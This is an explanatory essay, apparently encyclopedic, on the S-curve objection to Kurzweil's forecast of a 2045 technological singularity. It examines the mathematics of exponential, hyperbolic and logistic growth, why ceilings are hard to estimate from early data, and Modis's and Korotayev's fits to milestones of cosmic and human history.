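# The S-curve objection to forecasts of a technological singularity

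## The forecasts and the objection to them

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which technological change becomes so fast and profound that life afterward has little in common with life before. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly remarked that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The best-known forecasts come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the event around 2045 because measures of computing have grown exponentially for decades. The S-curve objection is that such trends are only the steep early part of curves that later flatten. Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, has made this objection since the early 2000s by fitting S-shaped curves to the history of technology and of the universe. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist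 with the US Navy, calculated the rate of innovation per person worldwide and concluded in 2005 that it had peaked in 1873.

### Kurzweil's law and the year 2045

Kurzweil (2001) set out his "law of accelerating returns" in an essay of the same name. He argues that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because they use the methods from one stage to build the next. Success also attracts resources, which raises the growth rate itself. A single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but he argues that another method then takes over and overall growth continues.

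Kurzweil added a small model of computing. In it, W is the stock of knowledge about building computers, and V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. V is proportional to W, because better knowledge makes better machines. W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better machines help people design the next ones. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the percentage rate of growth keeps rising, and he calls the result double exponential. In his data, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

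In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) used the law to make a forecast. In his models, the rate at which people replace fundamental technical approaches doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Ten years at twice that pace, ten at four times, and so on through ten doublings add up to 20,460 years of progress, about half of it in the century's last decade.

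The year 2045 has a different basis. In a question-and-answer piece about the book, Kurzweil tied it to his prediction that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. So 2045 is the year when an extrapolated trend reaches a level that Kurzweil chose. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, found it unclear why any particular event should happen at that level, or why the developments he predicted for the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough.

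In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2045 as the date for the Singularity and 2029 as the year a machine will pass a valid Turing test by conversing in text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He now limits his law of accelerating returns to information technologies, which become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He also changed the criterion for 2045, which is now that people will merge with AI and extend their minds many millions-fold. His main evidence is still a single line on a graph, showing the growth in the computing power that a dollar buys. The NZ Herald described him presenting 85 years of this growth and saying that the line showed why the Singularity was only 20 years off.

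By his count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the 2024 book as it did in 2005, and the doubling time is about sixteen months. In 2001 he estimated the doubling time at one year and expected it to keep shrinking. The two series may not measure quite the same thing, but if they are comparable, growth has continued exponentially rather than double-exponentially as he expected.

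### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Write x for the growing quantity and t for time.

In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate r stays the same. The equation is dx/dt = r·x, and its solution is x(t) = x₀·e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is 0.69/r, or 6.9 years when r is 10 percent a year.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. In the simplest case, that rate is proportional to x, so dx/dt = k·x², and the solution is x(t) = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t). The denominator falls to zero at t = 1/(k·x₀).

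The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic curve in 1838 as a model of populations limited by their means of support. The equation is dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/M), and its solution is x(t) = M/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))). Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the rate of growth is proportional to both the growth already accomplished and the growth still to come. M is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. The date t₀ is the inflection point, when x is half the ceiling and rises fastest; after that, x still increases, but by less each year. Penetration is x/M, the share of the ceiling that the process has reached. "S-curve" is a broader term for any curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens, whether or not it is symmetric like the logistic curve.

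In the table below all three curves start at 1, with r and k both equal to 0.1 and a logistic ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 2.42 |
| 46 | 99.5 | none (infinite in year 10) | 50.1 |
| 100 | 22,026 | none | 99.6 |

The hyperbolic column has a gap because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many fit into ten years. At that point the formula has no finite value, which is what mathematicians call a singularity. The other curves here don't have one. An exponential curve takes 6.9 years for every doubling, so its value is finite at every date. A double exponential is also finite at every date, because its exponent becomes enormous but stays finite. The logistic curve never exceeds M.

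The objection that nothing real can become infinite does not refute Kurzweil's forecast, because he wrote in 2001 and again in 2005 that growth rates would remain finite. When he explained the mathematical term "singularity" in 2001, he described a constant divided by a number that approaches zero, which is the hyperbolic formula, but the curves he extrapolates are exponential or double exponential. In 2024 he called the word a metaphor.

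Another difficulty for Kurzweil is that no date on an exponential curve is special. In 2005 he placed his readers near the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) plots one exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moves from time 70 to time 7. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn Kurzweil's graph in 1800 and found the near-vertical part in 1800. Kurzweil has since moved the knee himself, and in 2024 he put the start of the sharply steepening stretch in the early 2020s. Because the shape of the curve cannot supply a date, his forecast depends entirely on the level he picks.

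### The objection step by step

Set out as an argument, the S-curve objection runs as follows.

1. Every real growth process has limits.
2. Growth under limits follows an S-curve.
3. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential.
4. So the present trend will flatten, and will do so before a singularity.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that matter and energy can support only so much intelligence, though he did not expect civilization to approach that limit within the century.

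The second claim is more doubtful as Modis states it. He holds that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that all natural growth follows the logistic function. This is too strong as a universal law. A herd that eats its pasture bare overshoots and crashes instead of levelling off, and Modis himself notes that the logistic equation, taken in discrete steps, becomes the equation of chaos. But the objection requires only that growth slows and stops at some point, not that it follows the logistic function.

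The third premise follows from algebra. While x is small compared with M, the factor (1 − x/M) is close to 1, so the logistic equation is almost the exponential one. In the table, the two columns differ by less than 2 percent in year 9. The objector can therefore argue that a run of exponential data doesn't prove that the growth is exponential, but the same data give him very little evidence of where the ceiling is.

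Step 4 claims that the trend will flatten and that it will do so before a singularity. Only the first claim follows from the premises. To establish the second, the objector needs to know how high the ceiling is. Suppose a singularity happens when x reaches 1,000. With the table's ceiling of 100, it never happens. If the ceiling is a million and nothing else changes, the value in year 9 is 2.46 instead of 2.42, and the curve passes 1,000 in year 69, four days later than the pure exponential. With either ceiling, the curve is logistic and satisfies all three premises.

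The objector also needs to know when the curve bends. On a logistic curve with a known start and a known r, the ceiling fixes that date. On other S-curves it may not, because growth can slow early and then continue slowly for centuries towards a very high ceiling. In that case, a forecast for 2045 fails although the singularity still comes later. The timing also greatly affects Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress this century. If the pace of progress doubled each decade until 2050 and then held steady at 32 times the pace of 2000, the century would bring about 2,200 years of progress, which is a ninth of his forecast but still 22 times what a century at the pace of 2000 would bring.

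The disagreement is therefore narrower than its tone suggests. According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that his exponentials will turn into S-curves, but only after the Singularity, too late to make a practical difference. They disagree about how much growth will occur before the curves level off. Modis tried to estimate this from past cases (American oil production, transistors per chip, world population) by measuring how far the knee of each curve lay below its eventual ceiling. In 2006 he concluded that growth beyond the knee amounts to a factor of less than 100, and in 2012 he reduced this to at most 14. But the position of the knee depends on how the observer draws the graph, as Modis himself had shown. In his 2006 article, the knee for world population came at 28 percent or 8 percent of the ceiling, depending on when he took the population explosion to have begun.

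### Three claims that share a name

The meaning of "before a singularity" also depends on which singularity is meant. Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, identified three schools of thought that use the word and attributed to each a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change makes further change faster, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong version adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

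The intelligence explosion is a claim about a mechanism. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway process. In the strong form of the claim, which Yudkowsky defends, each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Intelligence then rises far beyond the human level before it reaches physical limits, though not necessarily along a smooth exponential.

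The event horizon view holds that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind, and so harder to predict. Yudkowsky traces it to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who, he says, coined the term "singularity". In its strong form, the view holds that nobody can predict that future at all, because foreseeing what such a mind will do would require being at least as intelligent.

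Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He would be predicting a period that is unpredictable according to the event horizon claim, and assuming steady progress when the intelligence explosion claim implies a jump.

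The S-curve objection affects these claims to very different degrees. It directly challenges the strong form of accelerating change, because that claim is only an extrapolation. The event horizon claim requires only that machines surpass the human level at some time, so it is compatible with a curve that flattens above that level. Yudkowsky's statement of the intelligence explosion already includes an upper limit, so to contradict him an objector must argue that the limits are low, not just that they exist.

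The Extropians, a technology-minded movement that flourished in the 1990s, once defined the singularity in their FAQ as the inflection point, when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. Every logistic curve has such a point, so the S-curve objection would establish a singularity in this older sense. Yudkowsky rejected the definition because it comes with no argument. He could not see what would follow from reaching that point, or what would make it interesting apart from its name.

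## What early data can tell about a ceiling

To rule out a singularity by a given date, the objector has to estimate the ceiling while growth is still under way. The usual method is to fit a logistic curve to the data so far and read off its ceiling, M. Whether this works depends on how far the logistic has fallen below an exponential by then and how large the errors in the data are.

### The gap between the two curves

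Going back in time, every logistic curve approaches an exponential, M·e^(r(t − t₀)). Continuing that exponential forward shows how far the logistic falls behind. Let p be the penetration, x/M. The logistic formula then gives e^(r(t − t₀)) = p/(1 − p). So when the logistic stands at M·p, the exponential stands at M·p/(1 − p). As a share of the logistic's value, the excess is

1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p).

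This comes to 1 percent at a penetration of 1 percent, 11 percent at 10 percent, and 100 percent at the inflection point.

Modis published a table of this gap in 2012, with values of 15 percent at a penetration of 13 percent and 100 percent at 50 percent. The formula reproduces both figures. Modis describes the gap as a fraction of the final ceiling, but that would be p²/(1 − p), which is 2 percent and 50 percent at the same two points. The column must therefore be a fraction of the logistic's current value. Modis thinks nobody can confuse the two curves once the gap reaches 15 percent.

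In practice, a logistic can be mistaken for an exponential for longer, because observers never see the exponential that the logistic started from. They fit a growth rate to the data, and the fitted rate absorbs most of the difference between the two curves. In Modis's own example, cumulative US oil production, an exponential fits about as well as a logistic up to 1951, when the total had reached around 20 percent of its ceiling.

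The table below compares two logistic curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of 100. The first starts at 1 with a growth rate r of 10 percent a year, and the second starts at 1.007 with an r of 9.7 percent.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| 15 | 4.33 | 4.31 |
| 20 | 6.95 | 7.00 |
| 40 | 35.5 | 48.5 |
| 100 | 99.6 | 6,217 |

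In the first 20 years the curves are never more than 1 percent apart. Someone who measures the quantity once a year with a typical error of 5 percent gets nearly the same data from either. Telling the curves apart would take several hundred independent readings over those years, instead of 21. After a century one curve is 62 times as high as the other.

### Why the ceiling barely affects early growth

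In *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the differential equation for logistic growth to explain the difficulty. The ceiling slows growth only through the factor (1 − x/M), where x is the current level and M is the ceiling, and this factor barely changes at first. If growth without a ceiling would be 10 percent a year and the ceiling is 100, the growth rate falls from 9.9 to 9.8 percent a year while x doubles from 1 to 2. A forecaster has to measure that 0.1-point decline to estimate the ceiling, but if each reading is off by about 5 percent, the measured growth from one year to the next is off by about 7 percentage points.

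If the curve were known to be logistic, enough readings would average out such errors. Three error-free readings would be enough, because the logistic has three constants. Armstrong's main point is that nobody knows in advance that the curve is logistic. A more general equation is dx/dt = r·x·H(x), where the damping term H(x) starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic, H falls in a straight line as x rises. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which H stays at 1 until x reaches half the ceiling and only then starts to fall. Growth is exactly exponential up to that point, so even unlimited, error-free data from this period contain no information about the ceiling M.

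Situations like this artificial example also occur in practice. The first people to adopt a technology may differ from the majority who determine the eventual size of its market. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics, each in a population split into a group of 10 percent and a group of 90 percent. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the two simulations, but the case counts matched for 18 days before separating widely. Similarly, whatever eventually stops growth in computing, such as a physical limit on chips, may have no effect on the growth rate today.

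### Fits to simulated data

Researchers can measure the error in a fitted ceiling by fitting curves to artificial data generated from a curve whose ceiling they know. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Modis (1994) reported some 35,000 such fits from a study with Alain Debecker. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the ceiling is below 20 percent with 90 percent confidence.

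Precision drops quickly when less of the curve is available. In 2012 Modis cited the same study for an uncertainty of up to ±75 percent in the ceiling, again at 90 percent confidence, when a curve is 23 percent complete. The present level is then 23 percent of the fitted ceiling, and the true ceiling may lie anywhere between 25 and 175 percent of the fitted one. Growth could therefore be about to stop or could continue to 7.6 times the present level.

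Modis quoted an error of 75 percent for the ceiling of 1.75 trillion people that he fitted to world population since the time of Christ. But the six billion people alive in 2000 were only 0.3 percent of that ceiling, and the error so early in the curve would be far larger than 75 percent. Error ranges of this kind are also valid only if the process is logistic.

Ceilings fitted to early data also tend to be too low. Wagenvoort (2026), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated 10,000 series of 50 observations from a logistic curve for each level of penetration. When the observations ended at 5 percent of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was only 40 percent of the true one. A typical forecaster would have expected further growth by a factor of 8 instead of 20, and an inflection point in about 7 years instead of 10. The downward bias lasted until the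 data covered 30 to 40 percent of the range, although the estimates of the growth rate were nearly right throughout.

Those fits used a method matched to the kind of error in the simulated data. When Wagenvoort used ordinary non-linear least squares instead, the median estimate rose to 70 percent of the true ceiling. But the middle half of estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. The median was also too low with other kinds of error and with the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that bends earlier than the logistic.

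Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warned that all fitting programs are biased toward a low ceiling. He compensates by making several fits with different weights on the data and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of American Nobel laureates proved 18 percent too low ten years later, which he considered within the expected error. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates drift toward a ceiling of twice the current level, which places the inflection point of a logistic curve at the present. They advise forecasters to treat such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think damping sets in early.

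This bias favors the S-curve objection, because anyone who fits a logistic curve to a trend that still looks exponential will tend to find that the trend is about to flatten, whether or not it is.

The choice of curve can push the estimate down further. Wagenvoort compiled 120 historical cases of technologies spreading and found that their growth was consistently asymmetric. The curve that fit them best has a percentage growth rate of r·(1 − (x/M)^β), where x/M is the share of the ceiling reached and β is around 2/3. The logistic has β = 1. The best-fitting curve has its inflection point at 46 percent of the ceiling, and its growth starts to slow sooner than the logistic's. At 5 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is already 14 percent below its initial value. A logistic curve slows that much only at 14 percent of the ceiling, so a forecaster who assumes the logistic would expect a ceiling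 about 7 times the present level when it is really 20 times. However, all 120 technologies had reached at least 80 percent of their eventual level, so the sample provides little evidence about technologies that stalled early.

### When growth has begun to slow

An objector who waits until growth visibly slows may still be predicting a ceiling too early. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted an epidemic model to Spanish COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the first lockdown. The growth of active cases was clearly slowing, yet the fit gave only a 26 percent chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak, and a 74 percent chance that it would merely slow the spread. Cases peaked around 18 April. This does not show that the probabilities were wrong, because Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March.

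The same slowdown was compatible with both outcomes. In the model, a lockdown lowers the growth rate from one constant value to another, and the curve bends during the change. The epidemic dies out if the new rate is negative, but if it is positive, exponential growth resumes at a slower pace until too few people are left to infect. With the median values from the Spanish fit, cases would go from doubling every 1.7 days to doubling every 31 days. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free data generated from the model and still found a wide range of possible futures, so better measurement would not have removed the problem.

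A technology's growth can slow in the same way, from one exponential rate to a lower one, without being near its ceiling. If Kurzweil's doubling time for computing per dollar really lengthened between 2001 and 2024, the slowdown could be the first bend of an S-curve or a shift to slower exponential growth.

### What a good fit proves

Kurzweil supported his exponential fit to US GDP with an R² close to 1. R², the square of the correlation coefficient, measures how nearly two quantities lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. Modis objects that a high R² does not validate the fit, since a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one are perfectly correlated.

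He is right, and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 shows that R² can be high even when growth is not exponential. An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A straight line fitted on that scale to the first 45 years of the curve has an R² above 0.99, even though by then the curve has covered almost half of its range and its percentage growth rate has almost halved.

Modis prefers to measure fit with χ² (chi-square), which divides each distance between the data and the curve by the expected error, squares the results, and adds them. For American GDP he obtained 1,112 with a logistic and 3,250 with an exponential, and concluded that the logistic fits three times better. But an exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic can never fit worse than the best exponential. The logistic's extra constant allows it to fit any gentle slowing, including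 a change to a lower steady rate.

The large χ² values are a further problem. When a curve matches the data to within their errors, χ² is about equal to the number of data points. If Modis used annual figures, he had about eighty data points, so either the logistic fits badly too or he set the errors too low. He had conceded in 2007 that for most such series forecasters can only roughly estimate the errors that χ² requires.

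His complaint therefore counts against logistic fits as well. He reported in 2007 that he had seen later data invalidate an excellent fit and the forecast based on it. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known growth processes and found that measures of fit alone were not enough to identify which process had produced the data. A better way to test either curve is to fit it to the early data and check whether it predicts the later data.

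### What to assume when the data cannot decide

Knowledge from outside the data can sometimes supply the ceiling. A disease, for example, cannot infect more people than there are. Knowing the growth rate also helps. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. But they had assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centered on the right answer. A forecaster who can't narrow the range like this would do worse.

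Completed cases can also help estimate a ceiling. Wagenvoort used his 120 technologies to judge which growth rates and fluctuations are normal, and his forecasts from 5 percent penetration were typically within a factor of two of what happened. The method leaves a much wider range when growth is still close to exponential. For solar power, it put present penetration anywhere from 0.3 to 14 percent. There is no comparable set of completed cases for machine intelligence.

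Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) responds to people who expect AI progress to level off, including a team that had fitted an S-curve to the length of tasks AI systems can complete. It proposes Lindy's law as a default for trends that nobody understands. The law holds that a process will on average go on for about as long as it already has. Suppose a visitor learns that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago. She should not expect an eruption within the hour, because that would mean she had happened to arrive at the very end of a very long cycle.

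The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's duration. Let a be the trend's age and T its total duration. Then a/T is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if a/T is no greater than a/(a + s), which has probability a/(a + s). This probability is one half when s = a, so the median forecast is that the trend will last another a years. Alexander dates the scaling of AI from 2019, which makes a = 7. The trend then has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years and a 2/9 chance, or about 22 percent, of ending sooner.

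The result depends heavily on which trend one counts. A trend that began in 2019 has a 7/26, or 27 percent, chance of surviving another 19 years, to Kurzweil's date of 2045. For Kurzweil's 85-year series on the price of computing, the chance is 85/104, or 82 percent. Alexander calls the 2019 starting date somewhat arbitrary. If the current phase of AI began in 2024 instead, the chance that it ends within two years rises from 22 to 50 percent.

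The assumption of a random moment also fails when people know how long a process normally lasts. The rule would give a woman of 80 even odds of reaching 160. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same kind of reasoning in 1993, and Sandberg and colleagues advise caution with it, citing critiques by Carlton Caves. The rule also gives the AI trend one chance in ten of lasting another 63 years, but a quantity that doubled every year would grow by a factor of nine billion billion in that time, which physical limits would rule out for many quantities.

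Alexander offers Lindy's law only for cases of true ignorance and agrees that understanding the process is better. He uses the law mainly to shift the burden of proof. In his view, anyone who says that AI will never reach some worrying level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why they don't use Lindy's law as their default.

But ignorance can lead to different default guesses. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the same style of reasoning, applied to a quantity's level instead of its duration, gives twice the present level as the best guess for the ceiling. Applied to duration, it gives seven more years, in which a quantity that doubles every year would grow 128-fold. The first guess puts a logistic trend at its inflection point now, while the second leaves most of its growth ahead. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know something about what limits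 the growth.

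## Logistic fits to the milestones of cosmic and human history

A longer record might reveal a ceiling that a short one cannot. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) fitted a logistic curve to turning points from the big bang to the Internet. According to his fit, the rate of change peaked around 1990 and will decline from then on.

### From 13 lists to 28 milestones

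Modis began with 20 turning points that he and some colleagues had brainstormed. They lay on a logistic curve, but critics suspected bias in the choice, so he looked for lists made by other people. The 13 lists he ended up with include the Cosmic Calendar, in which the astronomer Carl Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single year, lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, several tables of human evolution, and a list from the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. The thirteenth is Modis's own, which he included partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century.

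The lists contain 302 dates, which often conflict. Dates for the big bang, for example, range from 13 to 20 billion years ago. Modis sorted the dates into time bins that widen with distance from the present, choosing the widths so that each bin contained one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster became one of 28 "canonical" milestones. The last four, with their distance in years before 2000, are the Industrial Revolution (about 225); modern physics, the car and the airplane (100); nuclear energy, the structure of DNA and the transistor (50); and the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome (5).

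To turn dates into a curve, he needed a quantity that grows. He chose complexity, which has no agreed measure, and derived one from the notion of importance. A milestone matters more, he reasoned, the more complexity it adds and the longer the world then goes without another. Hence

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone.

He treated all 28 milestones as equally important, because he had kept only the most important ones. If I is their common importance and ΔT the time from one milestone to the next, the complexity that a milestone adds is

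ΔC = I/ΔT.

With I equal to 1 and time in years, the Industrial Revolution adds 1/125, or 0.008, and the transistor cluster adds 1/45, or 0.022. Complexity in this scheme is just the frequency of milestones. The Internet's value cannot be calculated until the next milestone occurs, so 28 milestones yield 27 values.

### Two curves through the same points

Modis plotted the 27 values against each milestone's place in the sequence instead of its date because, he explained, recent milestones crowd together too densely in calendar time for an exponential or a logistic function to describe. He then fitted an exponential, in which each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, and the slope of a logistic. The slope is a bell-shaped curve that starts out exponential, peaks at the logistic's inflection point and then falls symmetrically. If the added complexity follows this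 curve, the accumulated total follows the logistic.

Chi-square was 28.3 for the exponential and 20.2 for the bell curve, which Modis converted into confidence levels of 30 and 70 percent. The 30 percent means that if the exponential were right, errors of the size he assumed would produce a fit this poor or worse 30 percent of the time, which is no reason to reject it. Neither level is the probability that the curve is true. The difference of 8.1 between the two chi-squares is more informative. If the trend were exponential and Modis had the errors right, adding the bell curve's one extra constant would lower chi-square by that much less than once in a hundred times.

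But the error estimates are least certain where the logistic and exponential curves diverge. According to Modis, the exponential misses only the most recent point. It predicts 29 years between the transistor cluster and the next milestone, but the gap in his list is 45 years. The dates of these two milestones, 1950 and 1995, appear only in his own list. Because each milestone had only one date, he couldn't estimate its error from the spread, so he assigned it the average error, a choice he called arbitrary. A milestone for the personal computer around 1979 would have put the last point on the exponential curve.

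The bell-shaped curve of the logistic fit peaks at milestone 27.89, nine tenths of the way from the transistor cluster to the Internet, or about 1990. After the Internet, the gaps between milestones are 38, 45, 69, 124 years and so on, whereas the exponential fit gives a next gap of 13.4 years. In 2002 Modis counted the logistic gaps from 2000 and expected milestones in 2038, 2083 and 2152. In later papers he counts from 1995, which gives 2033, 2078 and 2146. Because the curve is symmetric, the gaps eventually become as long as they were at the start, and he concluded that the universe will last roughly another 15 billion years.

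While the paper was under review, a referee pointed Modis to 13 "critical transitions" that Richard Coren had compiled for a book on evolution. A logistic curve also fitted these very closely, but with its peak around 1860. Modis considered this exceptionally good agreement with 1990 given how coarse the list was, though he also called it fortuitous.

### The exponential that ends in 2020

In the exponential fit, each gap is 0.47 times as long as the one before. The gaps after 1995 are 13.4, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4, 0.7 years and so on. They add up to 13.4/(1 − 0.47), or about 25 years, so infinitely many milestones would occur by about 2020.

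Modis's exponential is a function of milestone number, not time, so it can become infinite at a finite date, which an ordinary exponential never does. When the gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor, the time left until the end point is always the next gap divided by 0.53. The frequency of milestones, 1/ΔT, is then 1.9 divided by the time left, which is the formula for hyperbolic growth in calendar time. The only alternative to the logistic that Modis tested was therefore a curve with a true mathematical singularity in 2020.

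In a 2020 update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis pointed out that this curve placed milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, published in 2022, he raised the number of missing milestones to five and took their absence as support for his original conclusion.

The absence of these milestones refutes the exponential fit, if one accepts his judgment of what counts as a milestone, but it doesn't favor the logistic over any other curve with a long enough gap after 1995. If gaps had stayed at 45 years, the next milestone would be due in 2040. If each gap were 0.8 times the one before, it would be due in 2031, two years earlier than on the logistic fit. Gaps shrinking by that factor add up to a finite time, so infinitely many milestones would still arrive by 2175. The lack of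 milestones up to 2020 is therefore compatible with a peak in the rate of change, with steady change and with a later singularity. It has no bearing on Kurzweil's date of 2045, which he derived from the price of computing.

### Kurzweil's 15 sources

Kurzweil used the milestones as evidence of acceleration. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he plotted the time to the next event against how long ago each event occurred, on logarithmic scales, and the points fell near a straight line. He presented the milestones as the work of 15 independent sources.

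Modis objected in 2006 that the data were his and that he had failed to make even his own sources independent. Boyer had sent his list without dates, so Modis supplied them. Modis's own list consisted of guesses, and both lists relied heavily on the other twelve. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online and that had since disappeared. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates, while most of the others covered only the compiler's field. Kurzweil's additional source was an average Modis had made of 13 of the others.

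In 2002 Modis noticed that in parts of his list Sagan seemed to report one event for each slot of his calendar, so the spacing of those dates follows the calendar's units. By 2006 Modis conceded that the exponential and logistic fits involved too many uncertainties to be taken seriously, which removes the support for both the 70 percent and the 30 percent figures.

The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now arrive about a week apart. Kurzweil replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that a log-log plot can't validly be extended this way. He is right about the plot, because the present lies infinitely far along a logarithmic scale of time before the present. The extended line can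 give a spacing of a week, an hour or a second, depending on where one stops. But this also makes the chart useless for dating a singularity, because it puts the moment of infinite speed at whatever date its maker calls the present.

### The hyperbolic reading

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov avoided part of this difficulty in 2003. Working with a list of his own, he plotted the number of turning points per year instead of the time to the next one. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied the same step to Modis's milestones and let the fit choose the date of the singularity. He obtained

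y = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. About 200 years before 2029 the formula gives one milestone a century, and about 2,000 years before, one a millennium. The R² is 0.999. For Panov's list, Korotayev (2023) reports a nearly identical curve with its singularity in 2027 and an R² of 0.9991. Panov in Moscow and Modis in Geneva didn't know of each other's work. Korotayev criticizes Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential when it is hyperbolic. On Modis's axis of milestone numbers it is both.

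If y is 2.054 divided by the time left until 2029, each gap between milestones takes up 49 percent of that time. In Modis's list of 28 milestones, the actual share ranges from 36 to 75 percent. Any list shows this pattern if its dates are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale that ends near the present. Modis's bins widen to match such a scale, and each supplied one milestone.

The high R² adds little support for the fit, because the frequencies differ by a factor of more than 100 million and a gap twice as long as predicted barely lowers it. Dates scattered at random on the same logarithmic scale would typically give an R² of about 0.97. Modis replies that his bins were not arbitrary, since he settled on them after plotting the 302 dates on several linear graphs. Panov's list shows a similar spacing, and people who compile such lists do seem to space events this way, but it is harder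 to establish whether the cause is history or human memory.

In a revised version, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev interprets 2029 as an inflection point after which global evolution will gradually slow, not as a date of infinite change. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* takes a similar view and compares the trend with world population, which left its own hyperbolic path in the 1960s. The fit implies that the trend must break before 2029, since nothing can happen infinitely often, but it gives no information about whether a gradual slowdown will follow.

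Applied literally from 1995, Korotayev's formula puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. By Modis's count, only one has occurred, so the trend has already broken. A defender of the trend could count deep learning as the 2012 milestone and large language models as the 2020 one.

### Smaller curves inside the large one

Modis also divided the record into seven phases: cosmic, geological, hominization, *Homo sapiens*, modern human, civilization and scientific. In each phase, he saw the milestones first crowd together and then settle into a roughly regular spacing. He drew an S-curve through the frequencies of each phase by eye because there were too few points to fit. The geological phase, for example, ended about 800 million years ago. Milestones then occurred at a fairly constant rate until the next phase began about 20 million years ago. This interval includes the Cambrian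 explosion and the rise of the dinosaurs.

By this account, the scientific phase was nearly complete by 1900, and the twentieth century was another flat stretch, with gaps of 50 and 45 years between milestones. Modis expects the next step to go down, but each of the six earlier flat stretches ended with a step up. So if the steps are real, a flat twentieth century is weak evidence for a peak.

David LePoire, who also works with nested logistic curves, draws a milder conclusion. In a passage quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Mathematical Models to Calculate the Acceleration of Innovation Across Time*, he expects change to continue but stop accelerating, and notes that only half of the discoveries have been made at the inflection point of a logistic learning curve. Modis says that a 2011 article by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas on profound social changes over shorter periods corroborates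 his forecast of declining complexity.

### AI as a milestone

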